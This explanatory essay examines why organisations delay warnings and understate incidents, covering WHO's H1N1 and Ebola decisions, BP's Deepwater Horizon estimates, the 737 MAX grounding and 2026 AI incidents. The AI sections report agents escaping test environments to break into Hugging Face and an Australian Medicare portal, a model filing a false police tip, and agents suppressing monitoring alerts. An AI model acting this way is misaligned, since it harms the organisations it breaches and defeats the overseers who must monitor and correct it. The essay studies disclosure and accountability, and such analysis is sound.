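The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 25 April 2009, days after laboratories in the United States and Canada identified the virus, and Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC the same day. On 11 June she declared a pandemic, the top level of WHO's separate six-phase influenza scale. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread and took no account of how ill it made people. Most patients recovered as they would from ordinary flu.

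When WHO declared the H1N1 pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many people had feared. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people had died in its first year, most of them under 65, so calling it a false alarm is debatable. But critics in 2010 had only the confirmed count and a large stock of unused vaccine to judge by.

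Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic to benefit drug companies, and the suspicion had some basis. Several governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal of money to manufacturers. In June 2010 the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO had also kept most Emergency Committee members' names secret. A few weeks before declaring the pandemic, it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. WHO's pandemic phases had never required such deaths, but the change looked like an attempt to fit the definition to the virus.

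WHO's Executive Board had already agreed in January 2010 to Chan's proposal for an outside review, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the review committee. At its first meeting that April, he said it would look into undue influence, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011) reported that the committee's preview, published in March 2011, defended WHO against the charge that it had overstated the threat. KFF, an American health policy organisation, quoted the New York Times as reporting that the panel had found "no evidence of malfeasance", although millions of doses had gone unused.

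The committee also criticized WHO. Its summary, reprinted in Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*, mentioned "some shortcomings", and the advocacy network People's Health Movement, in *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, considered the committee's criticisms of WHO's staff very significant. The committee faulted WHO for never giving a consistent account of how severe the disease was and for a policy of secrecy that fed suspicion. Its final report made 15 recommendations, which the World Health Assembly urged governments to carry out.

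Judged by motive, the accusation looks weak but not absurd. When Chan declared the PHEIC, early reports from Mexico described deaths among young adults, and nobody knew how deadly the virus was. By June officials had better evidence that most cases were mild, but the published criteria for the top phase covered only spread, and the virus met them. The failure to find evidence of commercial influence is some evidence against the accusation, though people rarely write such influence down. The contracts were flawed whatever the motive, because they tied large purchases to a scale that ignored severity, so even an honest Director-General would have triggered the same orders.

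### Whether the backlash slowed WHO in 2014

After declaring H1N1 a PHEIC in April 2009, WHO declared no other for just over five years, and it did not declare one for Ebola until August 2014. Several of the same people were in charge during both outbreaks. Chan was still Director-General, and she had answered for WHO's conduct before the review committee in March 2011. *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2011) excerpts her remarks. Keiji Fukuda, who signed the June 2014 memo advising against an Ebola declaration, had led the influenza response and defended it in public. After spending two years denying that they had exaggerated H1N1, these officials may well have hesitated to declare an emergency over Ebola.

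The evidence that the memory of 2009 made WHO timid is circumstantial, and some of it points the other way. In July 2013, WHO convened an Emergency Committee over MERS, a new respiratory disease, when there were fewer than 100 known cases. The committee advised against declaring an emergency, but WHO had been willing to consider it. In May 2014, Chan declared an emergency over polio. If WHO had become generally timid, that should have affected these decisions too.

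The reasons officials gave in June 2014 also do not suggest fear of another false alarm. Officials with that fear would have stressed that the outbreak might fizzle out, but Fukuda and Briand warned that Ebola might spread further and objected to a declaration on trade and diplomatic grounds. The backlash may have made them more cautious in ways they did not write down, but the reasons in the documents are enough to explain the delay.

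### When fatigue is a good reason to wait

The threshold formula can show how much waiting alarm fatigue could justify. Suppose fatigue is the only cost of a false alarm. Let c be the share of the next warning's benefit that a false alarm destroys, and q the chance that an equally bad emergency arrives while people still remember. The false alarm then costs q × c × m, where m is still the cost of a missed emergency. Putting that in place of f gives a threshold of

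qc / (1 + qc)

If one false alarm removes a tenth of the next warning's benefit and another emergency is certain, the threshold probability for issuing a warning is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Even if a single false alarm made everyone ignore the next warning, the threshold would be only 0.5. An official who thinks an emergency more likely than not therefore can't justify silence by alarm fatigue alone, unless one false alarm would spoil several later warnings.

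Fatigue can also add to the other costs of a false alarm. In the earlier example, society's costs were f = 1 for a false alarm and m = 9 for a missed emergency, which gave a threshold of 0.1. If a false alarm also removed a tenth of the next warning's benefit, f would rise by 0.9 and the threshold would rise to about 0.17. With the odds doubling every three days, the higher threshold would delay the declaration by less than three days. A missed emergency also reduces trust, so the justified delay is shorter still.

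Waiting makes most sense when the same people hear warnings often, the next real emergency is likely to come soon, and a better forecast is only hours away. These conditions may hold for a forecaster choosing between warning a whole county now and warning half of it in ten minutes. They may also hold in a hospital, where nurses who hear constant false alarms from monitors can miss a real one. An official facing these conditions should be able to say how many false alarms there have been and how people responded.

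The argument becomes a convenient excuse when the official has no such record or refuses easier ways of protecting trust. Mackie writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. The road-salting experiment suggests that giving the probability also helps. An official who won't give a probability, such as "one chance in five", and won't promise to explain the outcome afterwards is probably worried about something other than losing the public's attention.

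That worry is often about blame. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. In one, volunteers imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus. Those who would have to warn under their own names rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. A false alarm would presumably tire the public about as much either way, so most of that gap should reflect fear of looking foolish. The answers were hypothetical and the gap was modest, but an official with the same fear can easily describe it, even to himself, as concern for public trust.

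### Rare events with no record of warnings

Tornado researchers can calculate a false alarm ratio because forecasters have issued thousands of warnings. An official facing a new disease, or the first emergency over an AI model, has no such record, and one false alarm might do more damage. If people judge a warner by the share of past warnings that came true, and start by imagining one success and one failure (a common statistical way of representing ignorance), they give the first warning a one in two chance of being right. After one false alarm, they give the next a one in three chance. After 100 tornado warnings, 25 of them right, another false alarm lowers their estimate only from 25.5% to 25.2%.

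Fatigue matters less for rare alarms, however, because the next real emergency may be decades away, when few people will remember the false one. If a false alarm destroys a third of the next warning's benefit, and there is a three in ten chance of another emergency before that effect fades, the threshold from fatigue alone is again about 0.09. Both inputs are guesses, and nobody has the data to replace them.

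Lim told Nautilus that responses to tornado alarms may be a poor guide to how people would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state below a large dam, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the siren in July 2020, and residents jammed the roads trying to leave. The siren gave seven more false alarms over the next four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". This is a clear case of alarm fatigue, but a faulty machine caused it, rather than officials acting on doubtful evidence.

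In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. At least one resident later told researchers that he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. People may also never learn whether a warning was false. When no attack followed one of the American colour-coded terror alerts, for example, an attack may have been deterred or never planned.

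Governments, the main audience for a PHEIC, might also tire of warnings. After the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, many had unused vaccine and a grievance against WHO. But many also restricted travel after the 2014 Ebola declaration, which suggests that the contested 2009 declaration had not led them to ignore later ones, and that WHO had more reason to fear they would overreact.

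## Why companies report late or understate, from oil spills to AI incidents

A company that has spilled oil, or whose software has broken into somebody else's computers, often knows that something has gone wrong, whereas an official deciding whether to declare an emergency is usually unsure whether the danger is real. The company has to guess whether anyone else will find out. If it reports the incident, it can expect to lose some customers, face lawsuits and see its share price fall. It may lose nothing by staying silent, or it may lose much more if a reporter or a victim reveals the incident first.

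### What silence saves

Let c be the company's loss if it discloses the incident, x its loss if someone else exposes it, and q the probability that someone does. The expected loss from silence is qx, so silence is cheaper when

q < c / x

If disclosure would cost 10 and exposure would cost 30, the company saves money on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. This calculation includes harm to other people only if the company expects to pay for it.

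Share prices give a rough idea of c and x. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that American firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month when a firm disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed one. If those figures were c and x for the same attack, a firm would lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 19%.

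The two figures probably don't describe the same attack. Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks, so part of the 3.6% fall reflects the damage and would have followed an honest announcement too. If disclosing a severe attack would have lowered the share price by 3%, staying silent would lead to a smaller expected loss as long as the chance of exposure was below 83%. The comparison therefore understates how tempting it is to hide the worst incidents. Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated that managers disclose once investors see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. By then the share price already reflects part of the bad news, so silence protects less of it.

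### BP's estimates of the Deepwater Horizon spill

A company that can't hide an incident may still understate its size. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and left a well leaking on the seabed until BP capped it on 15 July. Nobody could measure the flow directly, and the official estimate rose for more than three months.

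| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

Early estimates of a hidden leak or a radioactive release are bound to be poor, so rising estimates don't prove concealment. Government scientists, with little data of their own, produced the figure of 5,000 barrels a day. But BP, which had better information than the public, kept repeating it. When the company released a half-minute video of the leak in May, Steve Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, used it to estimate a flow of about 70,000 barrels a day, which was much closer to the final figure than the official estimate.

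In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges and pay $4 billion. Most of the charges concerned the deaths, but one was for obstruction of Congress. BP admitted that a vice president had manipulated internal estimates to understate the flow and had withheld data that contradicted the figure of 5,000 barrels a day, while BP engineers were calculating much higher rates. The company also paid $525 million to settle a claim by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled investors. The SEC said BP's internal data included possible flows as high as 146,000 barrels a day.

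BP had a financial reason to prefer a low figure, because American law sets the civil penalty for an oil spill by the barrel. At $4,300 a barrel, the maximum rate for gross negligence, a flow of 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days would have meant a penalty of up to $1.9 billion. A judge found in 2015 that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, which raised the maximum to $13.7 billion, and BP settled that penalty for $5.5 billion. BP's guilty plea established that someone at the company had understated the flow, but not that the fine was the reason. A jury later acquitted the BP vice president of lying to federal agents.

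By the test of motive, this is still a much clearer case than Fukushima's rating. BP had the higher estimates at the time, and its records showed that someone had altered figures, which uncertainty about the flow cannot explain. The public learned this two and a half years later, and only because prosecutors could demand the records.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had been testing these agents in a supposedly isolated environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to a complaint described in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

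OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent but did not know whose it was. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced it the next day.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the announcements that other companies then made. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. The tests went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic contacted the three organisations but did not name them publicly. On 5 August Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three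 companies in May. The contractor Irregular ran the tests at Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

| Incident | Happened | Company found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Tests from April onward | By 30 July | 30 July |
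| Google's model breaches three companies | May | Possibly late July | 18 September, after a reporter's inquiry |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October |

The date when Google found out is an inference. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. But at least 110 days passed between the end of May and 18 September, so their figure is right only if they counted from a discovery in late July. Anthropic announced its own breaches then, which would have given Irregular's other clients a reason to check their tests.

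The false police tip shows why a single figure for delay can mislead. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam, and nobody acted on it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. Public disclosure came 83 days after the tip, but Anthropic was unaware of the tip for about ten weeks of that time and disclosed it no more than about two weeks after detecting it. The police criticised both the slow detection and the slow reporting. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while only slow reporting can show a choice to stay quiet.

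### How long companies take, and how much they tell

The most cited measure of delay comes from Manifold Security, which compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Manifold sells products that detect and respond to problems with AI agents, as SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes, so it gains customers if companies worry about rogue agents and distrust what suppliers tell them. Manifold therefore had an interest in reporting a long delay, though that doesn't make its dates wrong.

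The 70 days include the time before the company noticed, as in Philadelphia, so the figure does not measure concealment. It is also probably too short, because Manifold could count only incidents made public by 30 October 2026. An incident on 20 September, for example, could be in the ledger only if it was disclosed within 40 days, and incidents that companies have kept hidden are missing altogether.

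Manifold also found that, in its sample of 59 incidents, disclosures fully explained the root cause of only 24% (about 14) and gave the exact model and version for only 12% (about 7). Some omissions may be responsible, since describing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. That reason seems weaker for leaving out a model's version number, which would let other customers check whether they use the same one.

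Investors learn even less from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), a study in a peer-reviewed journal, started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The study could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

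Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as specific events. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the company gave only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and 84 of those warnings matched both. A shareholder could read that self-driving cars may crash without learning that one of the company's cars had crashed.

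Most of the seven incidents that appeared in the filings had already cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure or a mention of a related case. The formula predicts this pattern, because a company gains little by staying silent once the loss is in its accounts or the lawsuit is in a public court. Honest managers following the law would probably produce the same pattern, since companies must tell investors about events that matter to an investment decision.

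Chincholikar and Chawla did not judge whether any company had broken a rule. Most of the incidents were already in the news, so a company that left one out of its filings was seldom keeping it secret. They also could not tell whether companies disclose severe incidents to investors more often than limited ones. After they rechecked their coding, one of the 42 severe incidents and three of the 215 limited ones had a specific mention, and the sample was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to be missing and found no disclosure they had overlooked. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even at that rate companies would have disclosed only about 9% of incidents instead of 2%.

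The study provides little evidence about the companies behind the best-known incidents of 2026. It excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private.

### What a share sale does to the calculation

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which companies submit to the SEC before first offering shares to the public. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it, about $183 billion, linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a 0.7% fall in value would be $7 billion, and a 3.6% fall would be $36 billion.

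A company planning to sell shares can gain by disclosing an incident after the sale, when the price is already set. Suppose disclosing today would cost the existing owners $10 million. Disclosing after a sale in ten weeks would cost them only $4 million, because new shareholders would bear the rest, but exposure before then would cost them $30 million. If outsiders have a 2% chance of exposing the incident each week, they have about an 18% chance of exposing it within ten weeks. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.183 × 30 + 0.817 × 4, or about $8.8 million. This is less than $10 million, so the company would wait even if it fully intended to disclose.

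However, hiding an incident is riskier during a share sale than in an ordinary year, because investors can sue a company if its registration documents leave out something important. If that raised the cost of exposure from 30 to 60, waiting would cost about 14 and the company would do better to disclose at once. A share sale may therefore make a company more candid about large incidents, which lawyers will insist on including in the documents, and less candid about small ones that nobody would consider important to investors. No published evidence shows that Anthropic timed any disclosure around its filing. It announced the Philadelphia tip, and a batch of other unintended actions by its models, in the same month.

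Outside a share sale, an AI company in the United States often has no legal duty to disclose a dangerous incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026) wrote in a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless the incident exposes personal data, matters to investors, harms consumers or breaks industry-specific rules. Companies therefore decide for themselves in most of the cases that matter here, and their decision depends heavily on how likely the incident is to become public anyway.

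### Who can force a company to speak

A company has much less to gain from silence once the victim has published. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent when OpenAI realised its own agents had carried it out, and several other people were trying to identify the source. Silence would have gained OpenAI a few days at best. The company deserves some credit for announcing the finding within a day, but one thinking only of its own interests would have done the same.

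Most victims are less useful as a check on companies' reporting. Some never notice a break-in, and those that do may prefer to keep quiet, because a company that admits it was hacked also loses customers. The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached have remained unnamed. If neither the company responsible nor the victim wants publicity, the public has to learn of the breach from someone else.

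Outside investigators have filled part of the gap. Google's confirmation followed a newspaper's inquiry. On 28 September, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently without success. Nobody had reported those attempts before then. Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them. Outsiders often have this difficulty because they can see what an agent did to a website but not who was running it. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attack on an Education Department site by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. Either account alone would have left the public with incomplete information.

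Staff know more than any outsider, but there is less evidence of what they have achieved. OpenAI said it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because of safety concerns its researchers raised. This shows that employees can change a release decision, but not that they can get an incident published. The Associated Press timeline does not credit any of the disclosures to an employee, although a reporter's question may begin with an employee's tip. Staff who own shares also lose money when bad news comes out, and a planned share sale makes this a larger concern.

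Together, these checks can raise the chance of exposure above the one-in-three threshold in the earlier example, even if none would alone. Suppose that the victim has a 25% chance of exposing an incident, outside researchers 20% and an employee 10%, and that each acts independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 46%.

Companies also find it easier to admit a problem after a rival has, because they look less careless than the first to do so. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta followed six days later. OpenAI pointed to its rivals when California sued it, saying the state had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The disclosures also raised the chance of exposure for any company that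 had used the same contractor, so Google had two reasons to speak in early August, but it did not do so publicly until mid-September.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the tests were a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem, and that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

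The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and an order to surrender profits could cost far more. The publicity may matter more to the company than the penalties or such an order.

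California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. If the court agrees, hiding incidents or overstating safeguards will become more expensive for companies. Another 15 states, including Pennsylvania, have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

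But the state also used what OpenAI had volunteered. IBTimes UK reports that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's statements to the attorney general's office about cases where it lost control of agents in testing, and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper it published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been better off publishing less. Hoefer argues more generally that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

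In the formula, the suit raises both c and x, so its effect on candour depends on which rises by the larger proportion. If c rises from 10 to 20 and x from 30 to 40, the company will stay silent up to a 50% chance of exposure instead of 33%, even though exposure would now do it more harm. If a court punished the misleading statements heavily and treated voluntary reports leniently, the threshold would fall. The complaint, as described by the press, does not draw that distinction, but a judge could.

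### Does the time needed to investigate explain the delays?

Companies usually explain a late disclosure by saying that they had to investigate first. Finding incidents in old records is slow. If a person spent one minute on each of Anthropic's 141,000 test runs, the review would take 2,350 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Software can do much of the sifting, but somebody still has to work out whether a strange log entry was a real break-in or part of the test. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that companies also need time to fix the weakness an incident revealed, although he thought 70 days was far too long.

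Neither reason justifies failing to warn a known victim. As soon as a company believes that its agent has been inside another organisation's systems, it can tell that organisation privately and leave the public report until later. The victim needs the warning more than it needs the root cause, because it may have to change passwords or look for further damage. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about a breach of a government health statistics portal, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A first notice may contain mistakes, but companies can correct them, as WHO did with its mistaken Ebola case in Kinshasa.

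In the Hugging Face case, the test of motive gives little reason to fault OpenAI for the period after 20 July, because the company spoke the next day. The period before that is in dispute. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If engineers saw the signs and did nothing, the company had the information, but if nobody was looking, the fault lies in its monitoring.

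OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the victim had already gone public, but took a month to notify Australia of a breach that nobody had made public. The size of the incidents may explain some of the difference, since a month-long review of a minor breach is less surprising than a month of silence about an attack involving 700 agents. Google's case also looks worse beside its competitors'. By 5 August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches from tests with similar flaws. Google confirmed its own 44 days later, when a newspaper asked. If Google had privately told the three companies in the meantime, its public silence would be much easier to defend, but the Associated Press timeline does not record whether it had.

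None of these companies' internal records are public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone argued for delay to protect a product launch or a share sale. BP's emails and estimates came out because investigators could compel the company to produce them. California's subpoenas are the nearest equivalent for AI incidents, but the state says they have so far produced mostly blog posts.

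## Why governments hesitate when an important product is to blame

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. By 12 March regulators in ten countries, including China, Australia, Britain and Singapore, had grounded the plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, waited until the afternoon of 13 March. Associated Press (2023) called the FAA the last major aviation regulator to act.

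The FAA was part of the host government, meaning the government of the country where the responsible company is based. Affected governments are those whose people or systems are harmed by a product made elsewhere. Both kinds of government had reason to want safe aircraft, but grounding the plane would cost the United States far more than it would cost Mongolia, one of the countries that had grounded it by 12 March. The United States is in a similar position when an AI model built by an American company does harm abroad.

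### What the FAA knew before the second crash

By 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA engineers made their first estimate of the danger that day. They calculated that without a fix to MCAS, more than 15 of the planes could crash over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying. It had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019.

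The committee described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That average assumes a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and Boeing had delivered only 387 by March 2019. If each of the 4,800 flew for 30 years, there would be about one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. On that estimate, with some 350 aircraft in service for the seven months until the fix, the chance of another crash was about 2%. An official who believed that figure could reasonably have decided not to ground a best-selling plane. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

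The estimate was probably too low, because it assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly when MCAS misfired. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". If one pilot in ten had reacted wrongly and crashes had risen in proportion, the chance of another crash before July would have been about 20%. In February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, still described the Lion Air crash to two senior members of Congress as a "one-off".

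### The defence that the FAA was waiting for data

The day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries that the plane could keep flying. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". According to a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the plane because the two crashes looked alike. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said this suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review it.

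On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed officials that the two planes had flown similar paths. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the plane's wing flaps were retracted, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the order followed at 3 p.m.

The inspector general largely accepted the FAA's explanation for waiting those three days. Emails from 10 to 13 March supported its claim that officials wanted more detailed data, and the raw data they received on 11 March was hard to interpret, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The wait also carried a fairly small risk, since a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days is about 1.4% in three days, and less once other countries had grounded their planes. The inspector general found that the agency had followed its usual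 process, although HSToday reports that the FAA had not updated the underlying order and guidance in over a decade.

That defence applies to three days in March, but not to the three months after the December estimate. The FAA refused to tell the House committee who had known about that estimate and withheld its internal messages on the subject. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. Until 2017 he had worked for a trade group that represents Boeing. That is a reason to investigate his motives, as NISA's place in a pro-nuclear ministry was at Fukushima, but it is not evidence that he or anyone else protected the company. The published records neither show nor rule out such a motive.

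FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators had grounded the plane before they had data linking the two crashes, Shepardson reported. Those regulators probably knew no more than the FAA, so they must have been willing to act on weaker evidence. One likely reason is that their countries would not share Boeing's losses. U.S. airlines flew 74 of the 387 planes, about a fifth of the fleet, but the United States was home to the company that stood to lose billions. Regulators may also have followed one another. Once China and Britain had grounded the plane, any country that kept it flying would have looked reckless if there had been a third crash. Both explanations are inferences from the timing.

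### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, used them to build the most detailed timeline.

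| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, grades its impact "low" and takes the portal offline | 88 |
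| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI's internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then made the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. The company discovered the breach only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack in July.

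OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, during its daily check, and began testing the claim after the weekend. On 15 September the team confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, planned to tell the minister's advisers at a "regular catchup" two days later. When he did, the minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for an urgent meeting.

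By 18 September her staff were also worried that OpenAI might make the Medicare breach public. The company had just published reports of six other incidents, and news reports said it would release more within days. A staff member asked McDonald whether OpenAI planned to do so. McDonald later texted the minister's office that he would seek agreement that OpenAI "will not put anything in public domain" without mutual consent. The next day Gallagher's office told the Prime Minister's office and several other ministers. It also suggested telling Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

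### The company's delay and the government's

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI, saying "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His complaint was fair, since OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The government then took nine days to inform his office and five more to inform the public, so it was responsible for 14 of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement. The remaining 54 days, at most, passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

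OpenAI had the information by 12 August, which answers the first question in the test of motive. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". The need to investigate does not excuse a month's silence towards a known victim. The choice of inbox is also hard to explain, because OpenAI had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate reached easily on 16 September.

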